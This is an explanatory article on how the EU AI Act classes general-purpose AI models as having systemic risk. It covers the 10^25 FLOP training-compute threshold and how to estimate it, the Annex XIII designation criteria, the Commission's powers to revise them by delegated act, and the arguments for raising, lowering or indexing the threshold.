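# Revising the EU's criteria for AI models with systemic risk: training compute, parameters, data and user counts

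## What is an AI model with systemic risk, and how does a model come to be classed as one?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of its rules concern AI systems, meaning finished products such as software that ranks job applicants, and are stricter for riskier uses. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models that companies use to build such products. The duties for these models depend on what the models can do, as Tristan Marcelin explains in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

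Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must produce some documentation. A provider is the company or other body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Providers of the most powerful models must do much more, because those models are classed as "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" (systemic-risk models for short). A model can be classed this way because its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, or because the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides that it belongs in the class. The Commission can revise both the threshold and the criteria for its decisions without a new law.

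### Parameters, tokens and training compute

Under Article 3(63) of the Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. Examples include OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini. The definition sets no numerical threshold, and the European Commission judged a precise list of capabilities unfeasible, so its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) adopt a rough test. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. This test is only indicative. For example, a model trained with 10^24 operations that can only transcribe speech passes it but is not general-purpose. The guidelines do not bind providers, since only the EU's Court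 of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

A language model is, mechanically, a very long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training sets them. The developer feeds the model text cut into tokens, units that are often a word or part of a word, has it predict each next token, and adjusts the parameters so that the predictions improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP. One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. (The similar-looking FLOP/s, operations per second, measures the speed of a chip.)

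For the usual kind of language model, two numbers are enough to estimate the count:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters (those the model uses for a given token) and D is the number of training tokens.

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. To make a prediction, the model multiplies each parameter by one incoming number and adds the result to a running sum, which takes 2 operations. The training software then works backwards from the error in the prediction. It calculates how the error depends on each parameter, so that it can adjust that parameter, and how the error depends on each incoming number, so that it can continue the calculation in the previous layer of the network. Each of these calculations also takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so the backward pass takes 4 operations, for a total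 of 6.

The Commission cites a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues, *Scaling laws for neural language models*, for this formula. The formula is an approximation that omits the operations a model uses to relate the tokens of a text to one another. In large models, these operations are a small share of the total unless the texts are very long. The Commission writes the formula with total parameters and gives it for dense models, in which every parameter is used for every token, so total and active parameters are equal.

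Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is such a model. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the threshold. By the same formula, the training run crossed 10^25 FLOP after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through.

Compute and parameter count can rank models differently. One of the small models the Commission uses to illustrate the formula has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has less than a sixth as many parameters (600 million) but 36 trillion tokens, which gives 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1.7 times the compute. The Commission prefers compute partly because it combines model size and data in one figure that providers can estimate fairly easily, though it also calls compute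 "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

A provider may instead calculate training compute from hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. In one example, the Commission assumes Nvidia H100 chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, running at half that speed. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, or about 23 days on 10,000 chips.

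Legal rules partly determine which compute counts towards the threshold. The threshold refers to cumulative compute, which under Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. The guidelines exclude compute for safety evaluations and for exploratory experiments that only taught the staff something. They also exclude the compute used to train a "parent" model whose outputs are then used to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation. Estimates need to be accurate only to within 30%, so a provider that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may actually have used 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

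### Two routes into the class

Article 51, in the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, contains two conditions, and either is enough.

One ground for classing a model as having systemic risk is that it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The Commission treats this standard as relative and expects it to change as models improve. In principle, benchmarks and other technical tools should determine whether a model meets it. But the Commission had yet to specify those tools when it issued its guidelines in July 2025, so classification on this ground depended almost entirely on training compute. Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Parliament and the Council kept that threshold when they amended the Act in 2026.

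Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the requirement, or of learning that it will. Developers allocate compute well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate training compute before the main training run begins. With the notification, the provider may try to overturn the presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk, for instance because its benchmark scores fall well short of the leading models'. The provider bears the burden of proof. Pointing to safeguards does not help, because in the Commission's view a model with safeguards still poses risks that need continued assessment. The provider's duties still apply while the Commission considers the arguments.

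The other condition is designation, in which the Commission decides that a model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to high-impact capabilities. The Commission can designate a model even if it was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP.

The scope of "systemic risk" is open to argument. Article 3(65) defines it as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, with a significant effect on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. On a strict reading, a model without high-impact capabilities poses no such risk, however many people use it. Recital 111 supports a broader reading because it treats a significant market impact due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. The Commission also takes the broader view, writing in its Q&A *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* that models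 below the state of the art may pose systemic risks through reach, scalability or scaffolding (software built around a model to extend what it can do).

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that the Act is flawed because it ties systemic risk to the most advanced models. It says that models at any level of capability can produce discrimination or false output on a large scale, and that the wider designation criteria are still bound by the same narrow definition. The words "or an impact" in Article 51(1)(b) support the Commission's position, since they would add little if only capability counted. But a recital cannot override an article, and a provider would have a serious argument in court if the Commission designated its model for reach alone.

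### The seven criteria of Annex XIII

Before designating a model for equivalent capabilities or impact, the Commission must take into account seven criteria in an annex to the Act. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces them in *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. In plain words they are:

- (a) the number of parameters;
- (b) the quality or size of the training data, for example in tokens;
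- (c) the training compute, in FLOP or as indicated by the cost, duration or energy use of the training;
- (d) the kinds of input the model takes and output it produces, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state-of-the-art thresholds for each kind;
- (e) its results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how many tasks it can do without extra training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous and scalable it is, and which tools it can use;
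- (f) whether it has a high impact on the EU's internal market because of its reach;
- (g) the number of registered end-users.

The annex assigns no weights to its criteria, and Recital 111 calls for an overall assessment. Three of the criteria are also closely related. For a dense language model, training compute (c) is roughly six times the number of parameters (a) multiplied by the number of training tokens (b), so a model that scores high on (a) and (b) will also score high on (c).

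Criterion (f) is the only one with a number. The annex presumes that a model has a high market impact once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. Reaching that number does not by itself put a model in the class. Suppose a company offers a small model for sorting and answering customer e-mails, and 12,000 European firms register to use it. Criterion (f) then counts as met unless the company shows otherwise, but the model joins the class only if the Commission looks at the other six criteria, concludes that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the leading models, and adopts a decision. The company would not have to report its user count, because the duty to notify in Article 52 applies only to models on the capability route. A provider whose model passes 10^25 FLOP, by contrast, must notify the Commission,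 and the model stays in the class unless the Commission accepts the provider's arguments against it.

### What classification costs, and who decides

All providers of general-purpose models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. They must also keep technical documentation, though providers of free and open-source models can be exempt from this requirement unless their models are classed as having systemic risk.

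Article 55 adds four duties. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, track serious incidents and report them to the authorities without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack. Providers can show that they comply by following a code of practice or by demonstrating other adequate means of compliance.

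These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. According to the European Commission, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes.

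Under Article 101, the Commission may fine a provider for a breach by up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with €50 billion in turnover faces a maximum fine of €1.5 billion, while a start-up with €20 million could in theory be fined three-quarters of its annual turnover, although the fine must be proportionate. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and can also evaluate models and restrict their access to the market, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

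The Commission alone enforces these rules, through its AI Office, which is legally part of the Commission. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a model the panel considers dangerous. The panel cannot designate a model itself, and the Commission can act without an alert. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date.

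### How negotiators arrived at 10^25

The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no separate class for models with systemic risk. It dealt with AI systems and required little beyond cooperation from companies that supplied models for them. ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022, days before the Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position. In June 2023 Parliament voted for duties on all foundation models, as general-purpose models were then called.

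By the start of December 2023 the talks had stalled on this point. According to Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models, Parliament insisted on requirements; the Commission had proposed two tiers, and Spain, which then chaired the Council, was also pressing for two; France, Germany and Italy wanted "mandatory self-regulation". A tiered system needs a boundary between tiers. In an October position paper, Google (2023) had called thresholds based on compute, training data or user numbers unsuitable.

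Negotiators settled on training compute as the criterion, but their choice of number is poorly documented. Citing an analysis by the think tank The Future Society, Kutterer (2024) reports in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* that they debated values from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP, a 100,000-fold range. A threshold of 10^21 would have included models too small to meet the Commission's current test for general-purpose models, while 10^26 would have excluded Llama 3.1 405B. A July 2023 research paper on frontier models had already offered 10^26 as an example of a simple cut-off for potentially dangerous capabilities. Kutterer found it unclear how the EU's lower figure related to that proposal, or whether "dangerous" and "high-impact" capabilities were meant to be the same thing.

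According to Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023), which relayed a report by the news site Euractiv, a compromise text with the 10^25 figure and a new annex of criteria for designation was circulating by 7 December. The political agreement followed on 8 December. The Commission has since said that the threshold is meant to single out the most advanced models, and has estimated that a training run of that size costs tens of millions of euros. This explains why the threshold is near the frontier of 2023, but not why it is 10^25 rather than, say, 3 × 10^24 or 5 × 10^25.

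The first complaint was that the threshold was too high. The day after the deal, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker wrote that, to his knowledge, only GPT-4, potentially Gemini and perhaps one or two other models exceeded it, and he wanted it lowered (Hacker, 2023). Recital 111 calls it an "initial threshold", to be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve. By April 2026, the concern was that it would soon cover too many models. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported that tens of models were about to pass 10^25 FLOP (Bertuzzi, 2026). Experts and EU governments were urging an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

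## What may the Commission change, and where does its power stop?

The Commission does not need a new law to make the update that the experts and governments urged in 2026. Two provisions of the AI Act allow it to change the classification rules by delegated act, a binding measure that amends or supplements non-essential parts of an EU law. One provision covers the compute threshold and the tests for high-impact capabilities, and the other covers the seven criteria of Annex XIII. Parliament and the Council do not have to approve a delegated act, but either can veto it.

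Both powers belong to the Commission as an institution. The AI Office can analyse the evidence and prepare a draft, but the Commission has to adopt it.

### Two powers with different wording

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds in paragraphs 1 and 2 of the article and to supplement "benchmarks and indicators" as technology develops. In the Commission's consolidated text, the only number in those paragraphs is the 10^25 FLOP in paragraph 2. Paragraph 1 contains only the two grounds for classification, so it is unclear what threshold the drafters meant there.

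Changing the number is straightforward. If the Commission replaced 10^25 with 10^26, Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would no longer fall under the presumption. It would belong to the class only if tests showed that it matched the most advanced models, or if the Commission designated it. The wording also allows the number to go up or down. It gives two examples of relevant developments, better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms let a developer reach a given capability with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower the number. More efficient hardware lets more developers afford 10^25 operations, which is a reason to raise it if the class is meant for the most advanced models.

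The Commission's 2025 guidelines left open which tests to use for high-impact capabilities. The Commission could use its power over benchmarks to adopt a delegated act that names the tests and the qualifying scores.

Article 52(4), on designation, empowers the Commission to amend Annex XIII by "specifying and updating" its criteria, according to the text the European Commission publishes. Specifying a criterion could mean attaching a number to it, or settling how to count the registered end-users of a model that reaches people through other companies' apps. Updating one could mean replacing a measure that new technology has made outdated. Article 52(4) does not cover the 10^25 compute threshold and Article 51(3) does not cover the annex, so the Commission would need to rely on both provisions to raise the threshold and set a number for end-users.

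The Commission cannot change most of the surrounding rules. Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XI* reproduces Article 97, which lists every provision under which the Commission may adopt delegated acts. The list includes Articles 51(3) and 52(4), but not Article 3 (the definitions of systemic risk and high-impact capabilities), Article 55 (the extra duties) or Article 101 (the fines). So the Commission can change which models are in the systemic-risk class, but not the duties and fines that apply to them or the definition of systemic risk.

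### Is the Commission obliged to update the threshold?

In EU legislation "shall" normally creates a duty, but Article 51(3) qualifies it with "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". The most natural reading is that the Commission must change the 10^25 threshold once it no longer reflects the state of the art. The Commission is the first to judge whether that point has come, and on complex technical questions the EU courts usually step in only if it has made a manifest error. The Commission has no such duty to amend Annex XIII, because "is empowered" leaves the choice open.

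A deadline would make the duty much easier to enforce. A 2012 regulation on biocides required the Commission to adopt scientific criteria for endocrine disruptors, chemicals that interfere with hormones, by 13 December 2013. The Commission missed the date, Sweden sued, and in December 2015 the EU's General Court found that the Commission had breached its obligations (Case T-521/14). Article 51(3) sets no date. By contrast, Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces a new Article 2(13), on a different subject, under which the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" by 2 August 2027. A member state could still sue over the compute threshold, but it would have to show that an update had become necessary, not merely desirable. Its best evidence would be the growing number of models above 10^25.

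The Commission acts as if it can choose the timing. Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) reported in February 2026 on an internal document that "de-prioritized" the criteria for designating systemic-risk models. LexisNexis' summary of the same document, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), lists a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. It adds that the Commission may decide when to adopt secondary legislation where the basic law does not specify the timing, and that it was uncertain whether the de-prioritised measures would have to wait beyond 2026. MLex's undated notice, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reports that the Commission was to brief EU countries in September on plans for an update, which is still some way from a draft act.

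The Commission has followed the same practice on a larger scale in financial regulation. CMS's *Commission letter on de-prioritisation of financial services level 2* reports that in October 2025 the Commission told the EU's financial supervisors it was putting off a batch of "non-essential" secondary rules. Vixio's *Deprioritised, Not Discarded* explains that the Commission will adopt none of the 115 measures before 1 October 2027, and that where the law set a deadline, it would propose to amend or repeal the provision. The Commission evidently thinks it must ask lawmakers to remove a deadline but can decide for itself when to use a power that has none. This suggests it may also put off revising Annex XIII, since it has no duty to revise it and no deadline for doing so.

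Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, expected the Commission to use these powers often because training compute was growing so fast. By 27 July 2026, almost two years after the Act entered into force, it had not changed the compute threshold. His wider argument has held up better. He maintains that a threshold designed to be revised gives companies only procedural predictability, meaning that they know how the rule may change but not what it will be. For example, a developer planning a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP must plan for the full set of duties, although raising the threshold to 10^26 before release would remove the presumption that triggers them.

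### How long a delegated act takes

The AI Office would begin by gathering evidence and writing a draft. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has already done some of the groundwork, publishing six expert studies on classification in October 2025. Under Article 97(4), the Commission must then consult experts chosen by the member states, who advise but do not vote. Implementing acts, another kind of secondary measure, differ in that the Commission must consult a committee of member-state representatives before adopting them. The Commission also normally publishes a draft delegated act online for four weeks of public feedback.

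After adopting the act, the Commission notifies Parliament and the Council at the same time. They have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, which is 361 of 720, so absences and abstentions help the Commission. The Council needs a qualified majority. Neither can amend the act. If the Commission proposed a threshold of 10^26, for example, Parliament could not change it to 5 × 10^25 and could only block the act and wait for another.

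Parliament and the Council can shorten the wait by declaring early that they will not object. In 2014, for instance, the Commission issued a delegated act on bank contributions to resolution funds, which pay for winding up failing banks. Authorities had to start collecting the money by 1 January 2015. According to Parltrack, a database of parliamentary procedures, the act was dated 21 October and the Council cleared it on 12 December. Parliament voted on 18 December, so scrutiny took 58 days instead of three months.

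The table shows the estimated total time in months. The Act sets a time limit only for scrutiny, and the other durations are rough assumptions. The last row assumes that the compute used for the largest training runs keeps growing by a factor of four to five each year, the rate the research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024.

| Step | Fast | Ordinary | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence, drafting and expert consultation | 2 | 3 | 6 |
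| Public feedback | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Revision, translation and adoption | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Scrutiny by Parliament and the Council | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| **Total** | **6** | **9** | **15** |
| Growth in frontier compute meanwhile | 2.0 to 2.2 times | 2.8 to 3.3 times | 5.7 to 7.5 times |

In the ordinary case, then, the compute used in the largest training run roughly triples while the procedure is under way. Suppose the Commission wants the threshold to be a tenth of that compute. If it bases the threshold on the largest run at the time of drafting, the threshold will be about a thirtieth of the largest run when it takes effect. To make it a tenth by then, the Commission would have to draft a threshold about three times higher, based on a forecast.

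Either Parliament or the Council may also revoke the delegation at any time, though acts already in force remain valid. The delegation runs for five years from 1 August 2024, and the Commission must report on its use by about the start of November 2028, nine months before the period ends. The delegation renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes this by about the start of May 2029, three months before the end.

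### What Article 290 reserves for lawmakers

The Commission's power to adopt delegated acts comes from Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), one of the EU's two founding treaties. Parliament and the Council may delegate only changes to the "non-essential elements" of a law and must decide the essential ones themselves. They must also define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the delegation.

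The leading case on what counts as an essential element concerned border patrols at sea. In 2010 the Council adopted rules for patrols coordinated by Frontex, the EU's border agency, using a power to supplement the EU's border code. The rules allowed border guards to stop, board and search ships, and in some cases to take the people on board to a country outside the EU. Parliament sued, and on 5 September 2012 the Court of Justice annulled the rules (Case C-355/10). According to EU Law Live's summary, a measure touches essential elements wherever it requires political choices, and a choice is political when someone has to weigh conflicting interests on the basis of several assessments. The case arose under an older procedure, but *Where Human Rights Meet Administrative Law* (den Heijer and Tauschinsky, 2013) points out that Article 290 has made the question newly relevant.

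A change from 10^25 to 10^26 would probably survive this test. It would have large consequences for some companies, but lawmakers have already chosen to single out models with the most advanced capabilities and have told the Commission to keep the threshold in line with that choice. A threshold of 10^30, by contrast, would in effect repeal a rule that lawmakers adopted, because no training run has come anywhere near that figure and the presumption would apply to nothing. A new class of models defined by popularity instead of capability would also be hard to defend as a technical adjustment. Creating it would require deciding whether the protection of users justifies the burden on companies whose models are widely used but not especially capable, and the Court reserved that kind of weighing for lawmakers.

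A second line of cases concerns the difference between amending a law and supplementing it. The regulation behind the Connecting Europe Facility, an EU infrastructure fund, allowed the Commission to adopt delegated acts "detailing" the fund's priorities for transport. On 7 January 2014 the Commission did so by adding text to an annex of the regulation. Parliament objected that the power to detail did not include the power to amend. The Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide whether lawmakers must grant the power to amend explicitly. Its Advocate General considered the distinction between amending and supplementing purely formal, but the Court disagreed and annulled the act on 17 March 2016 (Case C-286/14), as the Commission recorded in the measure that replaced it.

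Under that judgment, a power to amend allows the Commission to change or delete non-essential parts of the law's own text. A power to supplement allows it only to add detail where lawmakers left room, in a separate act that respects everything in the original law. Article 51(3) contains both verbs. The Commission may "amend" thresholds, so it may change the figure in Article 51(2) itself, but it may only "supplement" benchmarks, so those must go into a separate act. For Annex XIII the verb is "amend", so the Commission may edit the list directly.

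In most of the cases that *Limits to delegation under Article 290 TFEU* (Chamon, 2018) surveys, one EU institution sued another, and member states brought two. An AI company could also try to challenge a delegated act. If the Commission fined it for breaching the duties attached to systemic-risk models, the company could argue in its defence that the delegated act behind the classification was unlawful.

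### Could a delegated act create a second automatic trigger?

The Commission could probably make a capability test a basis for classifying models. Suppose it adopts an act under Article 51(3) that names a set of benchmarks and provides that a model scoring above, say, 75% on them has high-impact capabilities. If a model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP then scores 80%, it meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a). Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and take on the extra duties, even though the Commission has not designated the model. The Act's wording supports this use of the power, since Article 51(1)(a) already refers to "indicators and benchmarks".

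A supplementing act must respect Article 3(64), which defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the Commission would need to raise the pass mark as the best models improved. The Commission also could not add a second presumption to Article 51(2), because its power to amend covers only the thresholds already there and its power to supplement does not allow additions to the text.

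A user count fits this route badly because it is weak evidence that a model matches the most advanced ones. The Commission could try to call it an "indicator", but the number of users depends mainly on a model's price, its marketing and the products that contain it. A cheap model built into a popular phone may have more users than the best model in the world.

The Commission could instead use Article 52(4) to put a number into criterion (g) of the annex, say 20 million registered end-users in the EU. This would be legally safer but would achieve less. A model with 25 million users would meet the criterion but still be outside the class, because Article 51(1)(b) requires "a decision of the Commission", and the power to amend an annex does not allow the Commission to change that article. The Commission would have to examine the model, hear the provider and give reasons. It is also disputed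 whether a large user base could be the only reason, and the answer depends on the definition of systemic risk. Parliament and the Council would have to vote for any rule that automatically placed every model with more than 20 million users in the class.

The Commission has more freedom within the annex. The annex doesn't assign weights to the criteria, and "specifying" them could plausibly include explaining how they combine. The Commission might say, for example, that parameter count matters less for models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Such guidance would make designations more predictable but not automatic, since the Commission must still consider all seven criteria.

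Whether the Commission could add an eighth criterion or delete one is less clear. Its power concerns "the criteria set out in that Annex", which suggests the existing ones. Lawmakers were more explicit elsewhere in the Act. Article 7 lets the Commission amend the list of high-risk uses of AI by "adding or modifying" entries, and a separate paragraph covers removal. The new Article 30(2), as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, lets the Commission add codes to a technical list, withdraw them or move them. The contrast suggests that "specifying and updating" means something narrower. However, updating a list often includes adding to it in everyday language, and a list is hard to keep up to date if nobody may add to it. No court has decided the point. The Commission could avoid this legal risk by fitting new measures under existing criteria, and criterion (e), on benchmarks and evaluations,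 is broad enough for most tests of capability.

### Guidelines and full legislation

The Commission can also change how the rules work in practice without using either power. It can rewrite its guidelines at any time, with no objection period, and the guidelines determine which operations it counts towards the 10^25 FLOP threshold. If a developer spends 8 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training and 3 × 10^24 on generating synthetic training data, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the model is above the threshold. If the Commission stopped counting synthetic data, the total would fall to 8 × 10^24, below the threshold.

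That change would contradict Recital 111, which expressly includes synthetic data generation. Guidelines can settle what the Act leaves open, but a court can disregard them if they depart from it. They do have some legal weight, because the EU courts expect the Commission to follow its own published guidelines or explain why it has not. For documentation, the Commission could go further and use Article 53(5) to adopt binding methods for measuring compute and energy use. However, Bertuzzi reports that in 2026 the Commission also de-prioritised the methodology for estimating energy consumption.

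Another informal option is for the Commission to accept more of the arguments that providers submit against classification. If dozens of ordinary models pass 10^25, it could exempt them from classification one at a time. But Article 52(2) reserves this for models that "exceptionally" present no systemic risk, so the procedure is poorly suited to typical models. Every provider would also bear the burden of proof and have to meet the full duties until the Commission decided.

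Anything beyond these limits requires a new law, and Parliament and the Council have just passed one. The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, made 43 amendments to the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026. The amendments skip from Article 50 to Article 56, so Articles 51 and 52 are unchanged. The regulation also changed Annexes I and VIII and added Annex XIV, but left Annex XIII as it was, according to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database. Lawmakers replaced three paragraphs of Article 97 to add new delegations, but kept Articles 51(3) and 52(4) on its list of delegations, with the same five-year term and right of veto.

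In the Digital Omnibus, lawmakers left the Commission its power to change the compute threshold and gave it no new instructions on how to use it. When the Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, the technology industry group CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that it failed to raise an "outdated" threshold (Euronews, 2025). *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that lawmakers removed several of the Commission's secondary powers that they considered not strictly necessary, including the power to approve codes of practice for general-purpose models by implementing act. Their silence on the threshold is weak evidence of their views on it, since the Omnibus was mainly about postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems.

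The Omnibus took just over eight months from proposal to entry into force, slightly less than the estimate above for an ordinary delegated act. Legislation is rarely that quick, but lawmakers had a hard deadline because the high-risk rules would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026. The AI Act itself took 39 months, from April 2021 to August 2024. If frontier compute grows by a factor of four to five each year, it increases roughly 100 to 200 times over 39 months.

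### Revision clauses in California, New York and South Korea

Other jurisdictions with compute thresholds assign responsibility for updating them differently. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether and how to update the law's main definitions, including that of a frontier model. It must favour definitions that developers can apply before training begins and that outsiders can verify. Only the legislature can change the 10^26 figure, by amending the law. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also includes a 10^26 figure in its text.

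South Korea has given its government the most freedom to change the threshold. The AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, imposes safety duties on AI systems above a certain amount of training compute but leaves the amount to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26 FLOP. The government can issue a new decree without a vote in the National Assembly.

The Commission's position is closer to the Korean government's than to the Californian agency's, because it can itself change the threshold, subject to a veto. Unlike the Californian agency, it is not required to review the threshold every year and publish the result. It could do so voluntarily, and regular published reviews would make it harder to argue that an update was not yet necessary.

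## Should the compute threshold be raised, lowered or made to move?

The Commission can raise or lower the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while cheaper chips and larger training budgets are reasons to raise it.

The choice depends mainly on the threshold's purpose. The threshold has to fall over time if it is meant to catch every model above a fixed level of ability, but rise if it is meant to single out the leading models of the day.

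*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) recommends raising the compute threshold to 10^26. It is one of the six Joint Research Centre (JRC) studies and does not state the Commission's position. Two of its four authors had a prior interest in the subject. Lennart Heim had already argued for compute thresholds in 2024, and Jaime Sevilla directs Epoch AI, which supplied much of the study's data.

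### Why the Act relies on training compute

The case for compute starts from scaling laws, which describe how a model's ability to predict text improves regularly with training compute. Researchers measure the model's prediction errors as loss. Across 231 language models in Epoch AI's data, larger training runs produced clearly lower loss. Compute is less closely linked to useful skills. According to Erben and colleagues, it gives a rough forecast of average performance over many tasks but is a poor guide to performance on any single one.

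Developers also know a model's training compute earlier than its test scores, which they can't get until there is a model to test. They have an approximate compute figure three to twelve months before training, when they plan the hardware, and a firm one in the last days or weeks before training, when they commit the chips.

A compute threshold also has two practical advantages. An outsider who knows which chips a company used, and for how long, can check its compute figure without seeing the model's design or training data. And because compute costs money, the threshold places the duties mostly on companies that can afford them.

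Heim and Koessler (2024), in a paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, add that more capable models carry more risk because many of their abilities, such as automated hacking, can be used for harm as well as good. But they want regulators to update compute thresholds as the technology changes and use other metrics alongside them.

### Checking the figure from the hardware

The alternative to the 6ND formula is to calculate training compute from the hardware:

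C = chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve, is usually between 20% and 60%, because chips spend much of their time moving data or waiting for other calculations to finish.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. Assume that training took 68 days, or 5.9 million seconds, at 40% utilisation:

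16,384 × (989 × 10^12) × (5.9 × 10^6) × 0.4 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This matches the result from 6ND. But an outsider who knew only the chips and the dates would have to guess the utilisation. A guess of 20% would give a total of 1.9 × 10^25, and 60% would give 5.7 × 10^25.

When developers disclose everything needed for both methods, the results usually agree within a factor of two. Erben and colleagues compared 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. That difference is small compared with the tenfold steps in which lawmakers set thresholds, but it matters for models near a threshold. If 6ND gives 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the hardware method gives 1.12 × 10^25, the model is below the threshold by the first method and above it by the second. Erben and colleagues propose requiring providers to report both figures and using the geometric mean (the square root of their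 product), which here is 9.5 × 10^24. The Commission's guidelines let the provider choose a method, so this provider could presumably report the lower figure.

Checking a developer's training compute from outside is harder than the theory suggests. Cloud companies hold billing records that would reveal a large training run, but about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and a developer could split its work among several providers. A regulator could also estimate a model's training compute from its test scores. Epoch AI does this for models whose developers disclose little, and its estimates are off by an average factor of 2.2. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which would have wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold of 10^25. Such an estimate can justify asking a company questions, but it is weak evidence that the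 company broke the rules.

### Could cost or energy use replace compute?

Annex XIII allows the Commission to judge training compute by cost, duration or energy use when it designates a model. Every company knows what it spends, but nobody has settled which expenses to include in the cost of training, so estimates can differ widely. Some cover only chip time, while others add failed experiments or researchers' salaries. The JRC study cites an estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, while the Commission has spoken of tens of millions of euros.

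Training cost alone is also a poor guide to compute. Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. From this, Epoch AI could conclude only that training took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, a ninefold range.

An advantage of setting the threshold in euros or dollars is that the equivalent amount of compute would rise automatically as operations became cheaper. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that chip performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, a threshold fixed at $7 million would rise from 10^25 to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP in three years. Over the same period, the compute in leading training runs would grow 125-fold at Epoch's estimated rate of five times a year. A fixed cost threshold would therefore fall behind almost as badly as a fixed compute threshold.

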